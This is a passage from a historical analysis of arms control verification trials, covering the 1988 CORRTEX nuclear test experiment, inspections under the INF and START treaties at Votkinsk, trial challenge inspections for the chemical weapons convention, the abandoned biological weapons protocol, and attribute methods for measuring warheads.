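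The experiment was more useful for working out procedure. Lamb writes that CORRTEX monitoring may require foreign staff to spend about ten weeks at a test site to watch the drilling and the placing of the device. They need to survey both holes, obtain rock samples and inspect the outside of the canister. Their cables can pick up the electromagnetic pulse from the explosion, which contains secrets about the weapon's design, so the host has to be sure that the recorders don't capture it. In 1988 both countries had to work through such problems with real weapons laboratories and security officers. Ifft says that the logistics were complicated but that the operations left both sides satisfied and more confident that they could verify the treaty.

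Participants valued the personal contact even more. In the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, Mikhailov calls the chance to talk with American nuclear physicists the main result, ahead of any monitoring procedure. Evgeny Avrorin, scientific director of a Soviet weapons laboratory, remembers that the two sides built trust step by step. Scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories had never worked together before, and they continued working together afterwards, which supports these accounts even if the project's success has made the memories warmer.

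The closest guide to the cost is an estimate for the monitoring rules that followed. Panofsky (1990), in *Verification of the Threshold Test Ban*, expected that applying them would cost a significant fraction of what the nuclear tests themselves cost. He also warned that monitoring would restrict how each country tested and might expose secrets.

### Whether the demand served delay

Supporters of a complete test ban argued that the administration had picked a method that could not help verify one. CORRTEX works only if the host announces a test and allows a cable hole beside it, so it cannot detect secret explosions. Archie Hamilton, a British defence minister, told Parliament in October 1988 that the joint experiment was "neither designed nor intended" to advance verification of a complete ban (Hansard, 1988). The two governments were not negotiating a lower yield limit during the years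 they worked on CORRTEX.

The best evidence of motive comes from current and former administration officials. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post on nuclear arms control, wrote in September 1988 that some officials saw the limitations of CORRTEX as virtues. He said they reasoned that time spent on a technique irrelevant to a complete test ban would make such a ban easier to resist. White House officials privately told *Scientific American* much the same.

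Van der Vink and Paine conclude that the strategy worked. Neither was neutral, since Paine worked for the NRDC and van der Vink had directed the OTA study that found calibrated seismology about as accurate as CORRTEX. Administration witnesses called the study flawed but supplied no technical evidence when a House committee asked for it. In Lamb's figures, the two methods also had similar uncertainties once seismologists had calibrated the site.

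The administration's reply relied as much on deterrence as on measurement. *Nuclear Testing* records a 1988 debate between Barker and the NRDC scientist Thomas Cochran. Barker said that the United States would have to test for as long as it depended on nuclear weapons. He argued that new delivery systems needed new warheads, and that tests also made weapons safer and harder to use without authorisation. He pointed out that the two governments had agreed in September 1987 to pursue further limits only as part of an effective disarmament process. On this view, the administration openly considered a complete ban premature, so it was not hiding a wish to delay one.

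That position is coherent, but it weakens the case for insisting on CORRTEX. If the United States would have rejected a lower limit even with perfect measurements, better measurements could affect only whether it ratified the 150-kiloton treaty. On ratification, the administration did at least say what result would satisfy it, and it kept its word when the Soviet Union agreed.

### The 1990 protocols

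The new verification protocols of June 1990 combined the rival methods. Each country could measure the other's tests above 50 kilotons with a cable in a hole drilled near the explosive, and inspect the site of tests above 35 kilotons. For specified tests it could also use three seismic stations in the host country. The American stations were in Oklahoma, South Dakota and Washington state. The Senate, which had twice failed to complete ratification, consented unanimously on 25 September 1990, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty entered into force on 11 December.

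The experiment changed the political judgement more than the technical one. Before August 1988 there was already good evidence that both methods could measure yields to within a factor of about 1.3 under the right conditions, and two explosions could not refine that figure much. The explosions did show that the CORRTEX procedures were workable at a foreign test site, which calculation could not have established. American officials also gained the on-site rights they had demanded, and senators no longer had to rely on distant seismic stations alone. In February 1990 the Bush administration dropped the charge of "likely" Soviet violations and referred only to what past evidence had suggested.

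It is hard to say how much of this was due to the experiment. Relations were improving anyway, and a foreign ministry official in Moscow told Paine that Soviet negotiators had wanted to avoid offending Washington while larger arms agreements were in prospect. Ratification also did not quickly lead to the lower limit that supporters of a ban had hoped for. The Bush administration told the Senate that it would need an undefined period of experience with the protocols before considering further restrictions.

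The Soviet Union monitored two American tests under the new rules before US testing stopped in 1992. The United States could not monitor any Soviet tests under them, because the last one took place on 24 October 1990, seven weeks before the treaty entered into force. The September 1988 explosion therefore remained the only Soviet test that Americans measured with CORRTEX.

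## Missile treaties that tested their inspections early or late

The INF Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987, required both to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Some of the equipment for checking compliance did not exist yet when they signed. Their next missile agreement, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), limited long-range missiles and bombers. The two governments agreed to try out inspection methods for it nearly two years before signing it in July 1991. Both treaties placed permanent inspectors at the same Soviet missile factory, so comparing them gives some idea of the value of early testing, although relations between the two countries also improved greatly in those years.

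### What the INF inspectors had in 1988

Decades of Soviet refusals had convinced American officials that extensive on-site inspection would never happen, so US agencies funded little research on it. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1991) describes how the agencies caught up during the negotiations. In late 1983 Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, began to study how inspectors could monitor the fence and gates of a missile plant. Sandia had no particular design until late 1986, when officials gave it three months to build a full-scale demonstration complex. Such a complex could show whether the sensors worked together, but not how the monitoring would work with Soviet hosts.

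The nearest thing to a trial inspection on Soviet territory came in August 1987, when American inspectors, under the 1986 Stockholm agreement, observed a Soviet army exercise with 16,500 troops and 425 tanks. This showed that the Soviet Union would let American inspectors in, which many people had doubted, but it did not show how they would tell one missile from another.

The United States set up its On-Site Inspection Agency in January 1988, which left about five months to recruit and train inspection teams before the INF Treaty took effect in June. The teams could practise at American missile bases, but their first visit to a Soviet one would be a real inspection. Roland Lajoie, who led the agency, said in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Teams Ready to Monitor Soviet INF Compliance* that few Soviets had ever visited these sites, and now "here come these American inspectors with their tape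 measures and their scales".

| Method | State at signature, December 1987 | When inspectors could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols and hand measurement at a missile plant | Sandia had worked on a demonstration complex for a year | July 1988 |
| Neutron detector to tell one warhead from three | Unfinished | After both sides agreed on procedures in December 1989 |
| X-ray scanner for rail cars | Not yet at the plant | End of March 1990 |

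The treaty called for the neutron detector. Inspectors needed it at former SS-20 bases where the Soviet Union now kept SS-25 missiles. The banned SS-20 carried three warheads, while the permitted SS-25 carried one. Sandia led a 12-month effort to finish the detector, which then needed approval from the Soviet Union and US export-control officials. Under the procedures described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, inspectors could take readings only from outside the missile's canister. The hosts watched, and both sides recorded the data.

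Negotiators also had to revise the inspection rules after 18 months of use. The *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, dated 21 December 1989, authorised some equipment and changed some procedures. For example, it reduced one measurement in the rules from 3.68 to 3.25 metres. A trial before signature might have supplied the right figure, but correcting it later seems to have done no damage.

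### The X-ray scanner at Votkinsk

The plant at Votkinsk, a closed city in the Urals, had assembled the SS-20 and two other missiles that the treaty banned. It still assembled the SS-25, which left the plant by rail in canisters large enough to hold an SS-20.

American inspectors arrived in July 1988 to monitor the plant for up to 13 years. They patrolled its 4.7-kilometre perimeter, checked every vehicle that left and took measurements by hand. By June 1989 they had 28 television cameras and an infrared device that sent each vehicle's dimensions to a computer. According to the Los Angeles Times (1989), the Soviet inspectors at the equivalent American plant in Magna, Utah, had four cameras and a striped pole. Neither side's equipment could identify a missile inside a closed canister, so the Americans wanted CargoScan, an X-ray machine large enough to scan a rail car.

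The US inspection agency's official history, on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, describes slow progress on the machine. Soviet engineers laid the foundation and built a spur line and a shielding wall during the first treaty year. The main modules were in place by mid-November 1989. The X-ray source arrived only after the December memorandum. American experts tested it in January 1990 and declared the system ready.

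In late February Soviet officials raised concerns about magnetic tape storage, joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. The American site commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, answered them point by point, but the Soviet officials did not accept that the treaty and the memorandum settled the matter. On 1 March a rail car came out carrying a missile. Peterson asked for a scan, and the Soviets refused to move the car into the scanner. Both sides agreed to park it in a building inside the American compound, where inspectors watched it constantly for eight days.

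On the evening of 9 March, plant officials announced that the car was leaving and more would follow without scans. Peterson declared that his government had lost a treaty right. He had photographs taken and asked the hosts to open the canister, as the treaty allowed, and they did. Two more missile cars left that day after only a manual inspection.

Secretary of State Baker protested to Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze. According to the Los Angeles Times (1990), this was probably the highest-level complaint about the treaty so far, and it reflected a fear in Washington that conservative critics would use the incident against new arms agreements. Experts from both governments spent five days at Votkinsk on the procedures and technical questions. They agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what the scanner could do under the memorandum. Inspectors were scanning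 the cars by the end of March.

Lifflander (2015), writing in the *Moscow Times*, also describes the quarrel as a disagreement over whether the machine was ready. The Soviets are not recorded as objecting that X-rays could not tell an SS-20 from an SS-25, so more tests in an American laboratory would not have prevented the dispute. A joint trial before signature might have, because Soviet officials would have had to state their conditions for the tapes and the radiation while no missiles were waiting at the gate. They may also have been stalling to keep X-ray images of a new missile from the Americans, and the quick settlement fits either explanation.

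### Trying out START before the text was ready

START was harder to verify than the INF Treaty because it limited weapons instead of banning them. A single SS-20 found after the INF deadline for destroying them all would prove a violation, but inspectors who found an SS-25 under START would have to know whether it exceeded the limit. Mobile missiles were the hardest to verify. In his June 1989 *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Scowcroft (1989) told President Bush that verification would be the most controversial issue in the Senate. He asked whether the United States should propose interim measures for mobile missiles in case the treaty took a long time.

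Four days later Bush announced that the United States would ask to start some verification measures before the treaty was finished. The American ideas included early monitoring at missile plants, practice inspections of the warheads on deployed missiles, tags to mark legal missiles, and advance notice of large exercises. The aim was partly to convince senators. "We don't want a START treaty dead on arrival on Capitol Hill," said Ronald Lehman, the head of ACDA, in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Emphasize Verification Measures at New Missile Talks in Geneva*. The article also reports that the White House wanted an approach that was recognizably Bush's own, and trials gave him something new to offer without changing the limits in the 400-page draft.

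That September the two foreign ministers met in Wyoming, and their governments adopted the *Agreement on Principles of Implementing Trial Verification and Stability Measures* (1989). They also agreed to give each other at least 14 days' notice of one major heavy bomber exercise each year, starting on 1 January 1990. START later added rules for the exercises.

In December 1989, the United States showed Soviet officials its preferred tag, a clear plastic paint full of tiny reflective crystals. An inspector would paint it on a rocket motor, harden it with ultraviolet light and record how it reflected light from several directions. The reflections depend on the random position and angle of every crystal, so the tag would be very hard to forge. Tags would have simplified inspections, because any missile without a valid tag would be illegal and inspectors would not need to know how many missiles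 existed. But the Office of Technology Assessment found that researchers had concentrated on the tag and its reader and neglected where and when inspectors would read tags. The final treaty instead identified mobile missiles by serial numbers that their owner applied.

Warhead inspections did reach the treaty, although the trials were probably not the reason. By July 1990 both sides accepted a quota of visits to check that a missile carried no more than the agreed number of warheads, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1990). They had settled the warhead numbers for existing missiles in 1987, before any trials. Practice inspections could still help with procedure, such as how to let a visitor count warheads without seeing their design. (Measuring the warheads themselves is a separate problem.)

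### Whether the trials slowed the talks

In June 1989, critics feared that the emphasis on verification would, intentionally or not, distract from the remaining obstacles to a treaty. The White House answered that completing START did not require agreement on early measures.

The chief Soviet negotiator's account gives the critics little support. In *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, Nazarkin (2021) recalls that the main obstacle in 1989 was missile defence. The Soviet Union had refused to sign START unless the United States promised not to withdraw from the 1972 treaty that limited such defences. Shevardnadze dropped that demand in Wyoming, at the same meeting that produced the agreement on trials. Nazarkin may exaggerate the importance of this change because he had suggested a similar one in 1986, but the U.S. Department of State's *Preface* to its START documents also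 treats it as a key moment.

The talks then took another 22 months. Nazarkin attributes many of the difficulties to differences between the two arsenals, since the Soviet Union relied on land-based missiles and the United States on submarines and bombers. Experts running a trial cannot draft at the same time, so the trials may have delayed the talks somewhat. But the negotiators would have had to resolve the disputes arising from these differences even without the trials.

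### Putting the missiles on display

START required each side to exhibit an example of each type of missile and mobile launcher, which the other side's inspectors measured and compared with the declared data. Bomber exhibitions showed which features distinguished aircraft that carried long-range nuclear cruise missiles from those that did not. Inspectors could then recognise the same types in the field. In the sampling formula, this raises *d*, the chance of recognising a violation. The exhibitions did not test whether inspectors could detect evasion, because the owner presented a genuine item and had no reason to disguise it.

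A separate agreement, signed on the same day as START, moved these exhibitions forward. According to the official commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Related Agreements*, both sides had to complete them within 240 days of signature so that accurate inspections could begin soon after the treaty took effect. Up to 15 inspectors could attend instead of the usual ten, because they might have many kinds of weapon to examine. The treaty could not give them diplomatic immunity before it took effect. The drafters therefore reused a promise of special protection from the trial experiments, a small but clear case of a trial shaping a later agreement.

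The 240 days ended in late March 1992, six months before the Senate approved START. Senators could therefore vote after the exhibitions, but both governments had already accepted the wording. The treaty entered into force only in December 1994. Govan, an American general in the inspection agency, attributed the delay to the break-up of the Soviet Union, which left four successor states to bring into the treaty. START took 40 months to go from signature to entry into force, compared with six for INF, but only because of events that nobody had planned.

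The INF Treaty was probably the most realistic trial for START. According to the inspection agency's history, START negotiators in Geneva studied the INF experience carefully. They could draw on results from real plants and missiles, including the dispute over the scanner. Like the INF Treaty, START adopted permanent monitoring at Votkinsk.

### Matching research to negotiation

The 1991 assessment by the Office of Technology Assessment used an executive branch scheme that sorts verification research by deadline. Work needed within 12 months adapts existing technology. Work needed in one to three years prepares for rules that negotiators might adopt. Research over three to ten years develops methods for agreements that nobody is negotiating yet. The assessment found that the government handled the short-term work fairly well and neglected the rest.

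Money was only part of the problem. In 1990 the Energy Department and the Defense Nuclear Agency, the main sponsors, together spent about $165 million on cooperative verification, including about $75 million on monitoring nuclear tests. But the Energy Department spent only a few million dollars a year on analysis for policymakers and negotiators, and much of that went to quick answers for talks already under way. A classified study costing about $1 million, meant to design a complete monitoring system for the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, was still unfinished some months after governments signed the treaty.

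Officials also expected research to follow current policy, which could change quickly. In June 1989 the United States still officially sought to ban mobile intercontinental missiles. By July 1990 it had agreed to allow 1,100 warheads on them, and it needed ways to count them.

The assessment gave Congress six options, from leaving the arrangements alone to creating a new arms control agency, without recommending one. It did argue for more systematic long-term research. This only partly supports field tests, because the assessment found that the greatest need was for analysis of how inspections, satellites, data and people would work together. It also accepted that a government that waits until it is fully prepared may miss its chance of an agreement. That risk was real in 1987, since few people had expected the Soviet Union to accept inspectors at all.

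### Why the INF methods could be repaired

Inspectors at Votkinsk worked without the scanner from July 1988 to the end of March 1990, about 21 months of the planned 13 years. This probably did little harm to verification, because they could still measure every shipment and, as the March incident showed, could have a canister opened. A smuggled SS-20 would also have needed a launcher, a crew and somewhere to hide from satellites. Two missiles that left without a scan could not have mattered militarily by Nitze's standard. The political harm was greater, because a dispute over operating procedures reached the foreign ministers while they were trying to finish two other treaties.

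Missiles are easier to inspect than nuclear tests because they are large, few and durable. Inspectors could hold a rail car for days while officials argued, and then open the canister. The shock wave from a nuclear test is gone within milliseconds, so inspectors cannot repeat a failed measurement on the same explosion.

Permanent inspectors could report a fault as soon as it appeared and learn what the hosts objected to. They also got to know their counterparts. George Connell, one of the first American commanders at Votkinsk, told The Moscow Times (2012) that he still had the greatest respect for the Soviet officers he had worked with. Smith (2020), in *Verification After the New START Treaty*, gives the annual cost of the American operations at Votkinsk and Magna as $12.4 million. He thinks the United States was wrong to give up this kind of monitoring in the New START treaty of 2010 to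 save that amount.

The INF Treaty also had a Special Verification Commission in Geneva, where the two governments could change technical rules without renegotiating the treaty. The commission handled problems from the plants, and its work led to the December 1989 memorandum. The American delegate to the commission also led the US experts to Votkinsk the following March. START had a similar body, where the United States accepted a Russian proposal that inspectors and their escorts at two rail-missile garrisons decide on the spot how to measure certain structures.

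A commission can correct a method only if both governments want the inspections to work. In 1990 the Soviet Union did, or at least did not want a dispute over an X-ray machine to endanger START. Fixing the inspections at Votkinsk also could not help detect weapons made elsewhere. Smith, a critic of New START who defends the older treaties, says monitoring at the factory gate was meant only to count missiles at declared plants. Russia later broke the INF Treaty with a new ground-launched cruise missile, which the scanner would not have revealed even if it had worked from the first day.

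## Trial inspections for the chemical and biological weapons conventions

Unlike a missile silo, which has one purpose, a chemical reactor can make pesticide one week and an ingredient of nerve gas the next. Inspectors therefore learn little from finding a reactor unless they also know what went into it, what came out and who received the product, and the owner may want to keep that information from competitors.

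Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, pointed out that the International Atomic Energy Agency accounts for only three elements, uranium, plutonium and thorium, whose radioactivity makes them easier to detect. A chemical treaty would cover a great many compounds, and inspectors would need many kinds of equipment to find them. Greco also reported that many people expected the treaty to put more confidential information at risk than any earlier arms control agreement.

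Biological plants are harder still to check. In 1999 the U.S. Congress listed the reasons in a law now printed in *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, part of the federal code. Companies make medicines with the same resources a government would use to make biological weapons. The raw materials occur in nature, and a small culture and some growth medium can produce a large amount of an agent. A single strain of bacteria can also represent much of what a company has invested.

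The negotiators' main solution was managed access, in which the host limits what inspectors see but still lets them answer their question. It mattered most for challenge inspections, which one state could request at short notice anywhere in another. The site could be a chemical plant, but also a command bunker or a nuclear weapons factory.

### Seventeen reports from twelve countries

Some governments saw the need for trials well before the Chemical Weapons Convention was ready. The Government of Canada (1987) tried to work out what skills, staff and equipment an international inspectorate would need. It found that resources were the hardest part to estimate without trial inspections of existing facilities.

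Many countries then held national trial inspections, in which a government sent its own stand-in inspectors to a plant or military site at home. The Conference on Disarmament (1990), the Geneva body that negotiated the convention, listed 17 reports of such trials among its 1990 session documents. The reports came from 12 states, including Egypt, India, the Soviet Union and both Germanys. Ten of the reports dealt with challenge inspections. The list also includes a quantitative study of the inspectorate that Canada submitted in August 1990, after reporting on two trials of its own.

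One of these Canadian trials took place at a Merck Frosst pharmaceutical site in Quebec. The draft treaty sorted dangerous chemicals into schedules, and Schedule 2 covered those that pose a significant risk but also have some civilian uses. The organisers picked a model Schedule 2 chemical and looked mainly at how the site consumed it and mixed it into products, and at how an inspection would affect confidential business information. This was a useful choice because a plant that buys a chemical and turns it into medicine has quite different records and secrets from one that makes it.

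France held its first practice challenge inspection on 6 and 7 June 1990, at an army ammunition depot that it described as "not particularly sensitive". It concluded in its report that more trials were necessary, which was reasonable because the first had been an easy test.

Greco found that several of the national reports agreed that inspectors and hosts solved confidentiality problems quickly when they cooperated, and that a neutral way of choosing sites would help them do so. He therefore preferred a West German proposal to select chemical plants at random over a British one that gave states quotas of inspections. The finding about cooperation deserves some caution, because both teams in a national trial work for the same government. A Soviet host and an American inspector would have started with less goodwill.

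The conference's list also includes a Finnish report on a round-robin test, in which laboratories in different countries analyse the same samples and compare their results. This kind of test can measure how often laboratories miss a chemical or report one that is absent. The organisation that now runs the convention requires the laboratories that analyse its samples to keep passing such tests.

### How Britain learned to show inspectors less

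Britain ran six practice challenge inspections at government sites over two years. William Waldegrave, a Foreign Office minister, presented the programme in Geneva in June 1989, while negotiators were still drafting the Chemical Weapons Convention (Hansard, 1989). Archie Hamilton, a defence minister, later told Parliament that Britain had been the first country to do practical work on challenge inspection. He said the inspections were meant to test whether Britain could show that it was complying while protecting its security interests, and to draw lessons for the negotiations (Hansard, 1990).

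The early inspections went badly in a way that planners had apparently not foreseen. *Inspections on Request* (Cooper, 1990), an article by a technical adviser to the British delegation, describes inspectors who had to fight for every bit of access. When they finally got into a building, they would find it empty, which made them more suspicious and led them to demand still more access. By protecting secrets as instructed, the hosts made an innocent site look guilty.

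The organisers responded with a procedure called random selective access, which they used at a Royal Air Force station where some storage bunkers held nuclear weapons. The hosts told the inspectors to choose 20 per cent of the bunkers, rather than argue over each one. While staff covered the most sensitive features inside, the inspectors waited and checked that nobody going in or out removed anything. They did not yet have the portable instruments that later allowed inspectors to confirm from outside that a munition contained no chemicals.

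At another site, where Britain designed and made nuclear weapon components, the hosts divided one very sensitive building into about forty zones, some of which cut across rooms. The inspectors could choose up to 20 per cent of the zones to enter. The hosts covered sensitive objects, but only those they considered too small to contain anything relevant to the treaty. In the most sensitive zones, they repeated the procedure with smaller sub-zones. Cooper reports that the inspection team, which included a nuclear scientist, still could not work out what the building was for.

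Cooper also claims that the free choice of zones practically ruled out chemical weapons anywhere in the building. This does not follow, because even if inspectors recognise everything they see in the eight zones they choose out of forty, their chance of finding a violation depends on how many zones it occupies.

| Zones containing prohibited items | Chance that inspectors enter at least one |
|---|---|
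| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 5 | 69% |
| 10 | 92% |
| 12 | 96% |

A government that hid a large stock of shells would probably need many zones or bunkers, so the method is fairly good at detecting the violations that matter most militarily. It is poor at detecting a small laboratory, which might fit into one zone, and the shrouds further reduce the chances of finding one.

The practice inspections could not have revealed this weakness because, by Cooper's account, nobody had hidden chemical weapons for the inspectors to find. They tested whether a host could protect its secrets and still leave the inspectors reasonably satisfied. The American warhead test of 1967 had faults, but it used fakes and so measured detection as well. An hour of calculation with the sampling formula gives a better idea of how well the British method would detect hidden weapons than the six inspections did.

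### What reached the treaty

Britain gave the conference its results in July 1990, in *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (United Kingdom, 1990). The convention opened for signature in January 1993, and its verification annex lists ways a host may manage access during a challenge inspection. The host may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover displays and equipment, and log off computers. It may also ask inspectors to choose a given percentage or number of buildings to inspect, and apply the same principle inside a building. Cooper had described all these measures in December 1990, so this is an unusually clear case of a field trial shaping a treaty's text.

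The origin of other provisions is less certain. The convention has a separate annex on confidentiality, which Greco traces to a French proposal of 1989. It also lets the inspectorate select many ordinary chemical plants for inspection at random, which is consistent with the German proposal and the lessons about neutral selection. But negotiators had other reasons to want both provisions.

The trials did not settle the main political question of whether a state could refuse a challenge inspection. According to Greco, by 1991 some people in the US administration wanted a limited right of refusal, mainly because they feared losing national security secrets. The British had held trial inspections at nuclear weapon sites to address this fear, with encouraging results. The United States had also carried out two trials, using an East German scheme in which inspectors would move to a more intrusive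 stage only if the previous one left doubts.

In July 1991 the United States nevertheless proposed a more restrictive regime, and Hansard (1991) lists Britain, Australia and Japan as co-sponsors. Greco explains that the inspected state would have had to approve the boundary of the site. Britain's trials gave it no obvious technical reason to support such a rule, so alliance politics probably mattered more. The final treaty gave the inspected state no right to refuse an inspection, although a large majority of the organisation's executive council can stop one.

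American legislators were still not satisfied, and the 1998 law that implemented the convention in the United States allows the President to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country for analysis. Inspectors have since made thousands of routine visits under the convention, but no state requested a challenge inspection in its first 25 years, so random selective access has been used much more in practice inspections than in real ones.

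### VEREX and the biological protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system. When the US Senate considered it in 1974, the head of ACDA said that verification would be "difficult". In September 1991 the parties asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to reexamine verification from a scientific and technical standpoint.

According to VEREX's *Report* (1993), the group met four times, for about two weeks each, between March 1992 and September 1993. It identified 21 possible measures. Some, such as interviews, audits and the sampling of equipment, required entering a plant, while others, such as declarations and the study of scientific publications, did not. The experts concluded that no single measure could reliably distinguish prohibited from permitted work, but that some, especially in combination, would strengthen the convention.

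The experts relied mostly on desk analysis, though they could draw on a few trials, such as a joint inspection that Canada and the Netherlands had held at a large vaccine plant. They could establish what kind of information each measure would supply. They had much less basis for estimating how often a measure would expose a hidden programme, because nobody had run a controlled test of the measures against one.

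In 1994 the parties set up another group to draft a legally binding protocol. Its mandate, reprinted in Dando and Whitby (2025), was to consider the VEREX measures where appropriate and to seek measures that were reliable, cost-effective and as non-intrusive as possible, which left plenty of room for disagreement. The resulting draft had three parts, according to the NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce the risk from weapons of mass destruction. Governments would declare facilities that could serve both peaceful and military purposes. International staff would routinely visit declared facilities without needing evidence of a violation. A state could also request a short-notice investigation of a suspicious site, outbreak or alleged attack.

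Several governments held trial visits during the negotiations. Britain and Brazil held one together in 1996, and others used vaccine or pharmaceutical plants at home. The organisers generally reported that visitors could learn what a plant did without taking away its commercial secrets. But most of these governments wanted a protocol, and they used plants whose operators had agreed to take part. American drug companies were the ones that needed convincing, and the trials could not show how a reluctant one would fare.

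### What Congress required

Congress addressed this gap in 1999. Section 1124 of its new law required the President to hold two series of trial investigations and visits, one at government facilities and national laboratories and the other at universities, vaccine plants, and drug and biotechnology companies. Defense Department specialists, and FBI staff where appropriate, would assess what secrets each trial exposed, although a private host could ask them to stay away. The President also had to study what results the inspections could be expected to produce and what they would put at risk.

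The law called for trials "both during and following negotiations", so the United States could negotiate and sign before finishing them. The report on the trials was due by the day the President sent a protocol to the Senate, but no President ever submitted one, so the deadline never arrived. The schedule was sensible, but Congress set neither a minimum number of trials nor a result that would count as success. It required only that the procedures be effective and adequately protect security and industry.

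PhRMA, the trade association of American drug companies, had already opposed routine visits and wanted any on-site investigation to depend on a specific suspicion. The companies' worry was partly technical. An inspector can test a chemical sample only for listed substances, as the chemical convention allows, but a swab from a fermenter may pick up living cells that somebody could in principle grow again. A trial with sealed instruments or analysis on the premises could have shown how serious this risk was, so on this point Congress had a good case for testing.

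Trial inspections could not settle other objections. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that inspections of private property under the protocol would threaten the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. Companies that volunteer for a trial consent to being inspected, so a trial cannot show whether inspectors could lawfully enter a company's premises without its consent, which only courts could decide.

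Cato also quoted the Clinton administration, which supported work on a protocol, as saying that it did not believe the convention was verifiable as the United States used the word. That judgement was based on the nature of the technology. The opening speaker at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in the administration's last years asked how far anybody could verify a ban when the same microbe and equipment could make a vaccine one day and a weapon the next.

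### The defenders' reply and the American rejection

Supporters of the protocol answered that it did not have to catch every violator. Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director for intelligence at the CIA, argued in a piece published by the Arms Control Association that a government seeking biological weapons would like to hide the work in a commercial plant, where it could buy equipment without arousing suspicion. If it had to declare the plant and might receive a random visit, it would move the work to a secret site. Working there would be harder and riskier, and any sign of activity could lead to surveillance and then to a challenge investigation.

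The argument is plausible, but it depends on two assumptions that a trial visit cannot check. The first is that making weapons in secret is much harder than making them under cover of legitimate work, though Congress had found that secret production needed little space or money. The second is that a violator would fear inspectors, but Iraq did not. It had made anthrax and botulinum toxin at its Al Hakam plant before the 1991 Gulf War, and afterwards it told UN inspectors that the plant produced animal feed. It kept up this story for about four years, although the inspectors had far greater powers than the protocol would have granted.

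The inspectors eventually succeeded. Trade records showed that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could have used, and in 1995 it admitted to having had an offensive programme. Both sides of the protocol dispute can cite this case. Visits alone failed for years to expose a former weapons plant, but combining them with records made the cover story increasingly hard to maintain. The case was also the closest thing to a realistic field test of biological inspection, because the host actually wanted the inspectors to fail.

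On 25 July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the negotiating group that the United States could not support the draft protocol, even with changes. He said the draft would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would put national security and business secrets at risk. The group adjourned without a text. *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime* (2022), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, dates the end of the talks to 2001. The parties have not negotiated a protocol since.

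### Whether trials made the difference

The chemical negotiators had more trials to draw on, including more at sensitive military sites. But trials are a weak explanation for why the chemical agreement succeeded, because governments also held them for the biological agreement, with fairly encouraging results. The two negotiations differed much more in their technology and politics.

Managed access lets a host cover any object too small to be, or to contain, the forbidden item. Greco notes that the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe let hosts keep inspectors out of containers less than two metres in any dimension, since a tank would not fit. The rule still works tolerably for chemical shells and storage tanks, but it fails for a vial of bacteria, which almost any object could contain. A militarily useful chemical arsenal runs to many tonnes, while a biological programme can keep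 its seed cultures in a freezer and grow them when needed. All of this could be worked out without a field test.

Industry mattered at least as much. Greco describes how the main Western chemical associations supported the chemical convention in principle from the late 1980s, met the negotiators regularly and offered their own proposals. Many of their members already underwent regular health and environmental inspections. The trials gave the associations and negotiators practical work to do together. In the biological talks, the most powerful national industry opposed a central part of the system, and an administration sceptical of new arms control treaties took office in Washington before the text was finished.

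More American trials might have answered Mahley's complaint about business secrets. They could hardly have answered his other complaint, that the protocol would detect too little, because supporters and opponents already knew that it could not provide the same assurance as inspections of missiles or chemical stocks, and disagreed about whether a modest improvement was adequate. That second complaint alone would probably have been enough for his government to reject the protocol.

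### Visits without a protocol

In December 2022 the parties to the biological convention set up a working group to strengthen the convention, and the group's topics included compliance and verification. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. He did not describe how the system would work, so there was not yet a method to test.

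Some governments have invited foreign experts to see their laboratories, though no treaty requires them to. France held the first of these "peer reviews" in 2013. In 2018 Georgia let foreign experts into the Lugar laboratory in Tbilisi, which was built with American money and which Russia had accused of secret weapons work. The visits give hosts and guests some practice, but they are demonstrations, because the host chooses the site, sets the programme and invites the visitors. Russia went on making its accusations after the Tbilisi visit.

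## Warhead measurement trials held without a treaty

Confirming that a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead is difficult because the owner will not let foreigners look inside. This is so even though a warhead is radioactive, belongs to one of a few types and, unlike a vaccine plant, has no civilian use. In the 1967 test, inspectors who saw only the outside of the weapons recognised hardly any of the fakes. Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to build instruments that measure a warhead and show inspectors only whether it passed. They have had to test these instruments without a treaty that called for them.

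### Attributes and templates

With the attribute method, the two sides agree on a few properties that a warhead must have, and an instrument checks for each one. American equipment built for a demonstration in 2000 checked six attributes of plutonium.

| Attribute | Requirement | What a failure might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Clear gamma-ray peaks typical of plutonium | The object contains some other radioactive source |
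| Isotopic ratio | Less than one part plutonium-240 to ten parts plutonium-239 | The plutonium is not weapon-grade |
| Mass | At least 500 grams | The host has put in a token amount |
| Age | Older than 1 January 1997 | The host produced the plutonium recently |
| Absence of oxide | Neutron and gamma readings that do not indicate oxide | The container holds powder instead of metal |
| Symmetry | All eight groups of neutron detectors within 15 per cent of their average | The container holds loose pieces instead of a weapon core |

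The mass requirement is low to protect secret warhead designs. The United States has disclosed that every American plutonium core, or pit, contains at least 500 grams, and a higher threshold would reveal more. But the low threshold makes cheating possible. If a pit contained 4 kg, for example, a host could recast it as eight symmetrical 500-gram objects and claim credit for eight warheads.

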